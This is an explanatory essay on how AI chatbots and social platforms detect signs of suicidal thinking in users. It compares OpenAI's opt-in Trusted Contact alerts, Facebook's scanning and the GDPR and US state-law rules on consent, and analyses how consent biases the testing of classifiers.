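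In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and data regulator, the company began sending human reviewers the UK posts that the software found. The EU was still excluded at that point, even though the UK had kept its own version of the EU's privacy law after leaving, so the law seems to have left regulators some room to decide. *Suicide prevention*, Meta's current page on the subject, mentions using the technology to get help to people "in many countries" but doesn't list them.

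### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which the company began rolling out on 7 May 2026, asks for agreement before it tells anyone. The launch post from OpenAI and the help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. A user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it. The feature stays off until they do.
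3. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It names the user and explains that suicide came up, but includes no transcript or details.

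The feature avoids most of what people disliked about Radar. A person checks each flag, and the alert goes to someone the user chose. The user and that contact have both agreed to the arrangement, and either can end it at any time.

OpenAI also promises that no one will review a conversation for this purpose unless the user has received the notice in step 4. This is fairer than reading the conversation secretly, and the notice gives the user a chance to contact their friend first. But it also warns someone who doesn't want to be stopped, and the two pages don't explain whether removing the contact at that moment would cancel the alert.

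The alert's usefulness depends on whether the contact sees it and knows what to do. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental-health care, and its sample message tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe.

Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. The reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), her editor and several other users had never received a message about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see it mentioned during set-up either. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it said she might be thinking of another app, and didn't confirm that the feature existed until they pressed it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

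That is a bad moment to start, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. People in her focus groups, many of whom had been suicidal, wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. It hasn't reported in these pages how many alerts it has sent, how many were justified, or whether the contacts got in touch. Without such figures, we can't tell whether the feature helps.

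### Agreeing to the alert is not agreeing to the scanning

A user who names a trusted contact has agreed that OpenAI may tell that person about a crisis. But OpenAI also scans the conversations of users who haven't named one. ChatGPT can suggest the feature to them, so it must be able to detect distress in what they write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a broader set of automated systems that analyse what users write for signs of harmful activity, and trained staff who assess the conversations these systems flag. It mentions no opt-in for the automated analysis or the staff review.

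| System | Did users opt in to the scanning? | Who reads flagged text? | Who may hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | No | Anyone who subscribed | The subscriber |
| Facebook, outside the EU | No | Trained staff | Emergency services |
| Anthropic's crisis banner | No | Nobody, to show the banner | Only the user |
| Trusted Contact | No, only to the alert | Trained staff | The chosen contact |

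Teenagers don't choose a contact in the way adults do. If a parent has linked their account to the teenager's, OpenAI may, after a human review, notify the parent of possible signs of acute distress. The parent doesn't see the conversation.

The same post mentions police only for an imminent and credible risk to other people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. Under the stated policy, these should be cases of threatened violence rather than suicide.

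But users may not distinguish between the two. Futurism's *People furious OpenAI reporting police* shows that, after an earlier announcement about police referrals, some users thought OpenAI was passing on their conversations generally. It quotes a public defender who was worried about lawyers, because they often write about crimes for work. This is the same topic confound, but being referred to the police is worse than being shown an unwanted helpline number.

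### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, makes health data a special category. It defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. A score for suicidal thoughts seems to fit this definition, even if a program calculated it from a conversation about something else.

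Article 9 forbids the use of such data unless one of a list of exceptions applies. Three of them matter most here:

- The person has given explicit consent to a specified purpose. Accepting general terms of service is unlikely to be enough.
- The person has "manifestly made public" the data. This could cover some tweets, but not a private chat.
- Someone's vital interests are at stake and the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This fits an unconscious patient better than a suicidal user who is still typing.

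A company's "legitimate interests", which can justify the use of ordinary personal data, are not on the list. According to its help page, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, and in exceptional cases on vital interests, to use the contact's details rather than the user's conversations. Naming a contact could supply the explicit consent that Facebook's system lacked, at least for alerting that person. It would be harder to argue that that consent covers scanning the chats of people who never named anyone. Other exceptions cover health care and important public interests, but these usually depend on further national or EU law or on a health professional's involvement.

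By contrast, two American state laws require chatbot operators to act when users express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the protocol online. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. It also requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation.

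An operator can't refer people who express suicidal thoughts without some way of detecting them, so both states in effect require detection, which European law restricts. Neither law requires the operator to ask for consent first or sets a minimum accuracy. The operator also doesn't have to call the police or a relative, so a banner like Anthropic's may be enough. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion is open to argument.

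From July 2027, California's law also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what their protocols are. The reports must not include personal information about users. Companies publish little of this today. Anthropic's transparency page (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 child-safety reports for the first half of the year, but no figure for crisis banners.

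The new figures will be easy to misread because they count flags, not suicidal people. If one company reports 2 million referrals and another reports 1 million, the first may have more suicidal users, a lower threshold, or more users overall. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the required count comes without the error rates needed to correct it.

### How consent changes the sample

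Consent also determines whose text researchers can use to test a classifier. In the 2013 Twitter study, 40% of the people who completed the survey shared a public account. In the Facebook study of emergency patients, 26% agreed to take part and only 10% then logged in to Facebook. The audit of Ash used only sessions from people who had opted in to research.

Suppose that a share *a* of distressed users consent to a test, and that the classifier's sensitivity is Se₁ for them and Se₂ for the rest. Its sensitivity for everyone is

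Se = a·Se₁ + (1 − a)·Se₂

The test measures only Se₁, the classifier's sensitivity among people who consented. If 26% consent and the classifier catches 80% of them, but only 40% of the others because they are more guarded, its overall sensitivity is about 50%. With no information about the people who refused, it could be anywhere from 21% to 95%. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, because it would only measure Se₁ more precisely.

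Testing on volunteers probably makes classifiers look better than they are, because guarded users seldom volunteer. It could make them look worse if people with the most obvious distress were too ill or too ashamed to volunteer.

A company can partly check whether users who opted in to research differ from the rest, without anyone reading private chats, by comparing how often its classifier flags each group. A large difference means the volunteers are unusual, but they may still be unusual if the rates match, because the classifier doesn't flag distress that people hide.

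Restrictions on who may read flagged text have a similar effect. Facebook trained its classifier on its reviewers' decisions, but in the EU those reviewers could see only posts that another user had reported. The company therefore couldn't get a reviewer's judgement there on posts that no friend had noticed, which are the ones where automatic detection matters most. Trusted Contact's reviewers see only what the automated systems have flagged, so they can correct false alarms but can't find cases the systems missed.

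### Privacy and the duty to respond

The case for acting without consent is strongest when the user has confided only in the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She hadn't told her parents or best friend how bad things were, and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Sophie had used it as a therapist. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called.

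Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk. A company that can detect such intent but only displays a phone number is arguably doing too little.

The argument against alerting someone is that people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. Mason Marks, a physician and legal scholar, warned in MPR News that Facebook users who feared a visit from the police might stop talking openly about suicide. If chatbot users did the same, they would no longer get whatever help the conversation gave them, and the company would lose the evidence it meant to act on.

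Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *A* be the average benefit of an alert to a suicidal user, *L* the benefit of being able to tell the chatbot at all, and *d* the share who stop telling it once alerts are compulsory. Leaving aside the harm of false alarms, compulsory alerts do more good than harm only if

d < Se·A / (Se·A + L)

If sensitivity is 80% and *A* equals *L*, alerts are worthwhile as long as fewer than 44% of suicidal users go silent. If an alert does only a quarter as much good as the conversation, the limit is 17%. False alarms would lower both limits. Nobody has measured *d*, *A* or *L* for a chatbot.

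Opt-in alerts mostly avoid discouraging people from confiding, because anyone who doesn't want them can choose not to name a contact. But they may miss the people who are most alone, and someone in Rottenberg's position might well not have named anyone. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

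A sensible compromise is to ask for more explicit consent as the response becomes more intrusive. Only the user sees a banner, and a mistaken one does little harm, so it can reasonably appear without an opt-in if the company is open about the scanning. The company should alert a friend only if the user has agreed to it. Sending the police to someone who hasn't agreed would need much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag, as well as a local service that can respond safely.

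For the alerts, Wilcox suggests offering Trusted Contact to every user before any emergency. OpenAI could do this when people create an account, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. More people would probably name someone, and those who declined would at least have known they had the choice.
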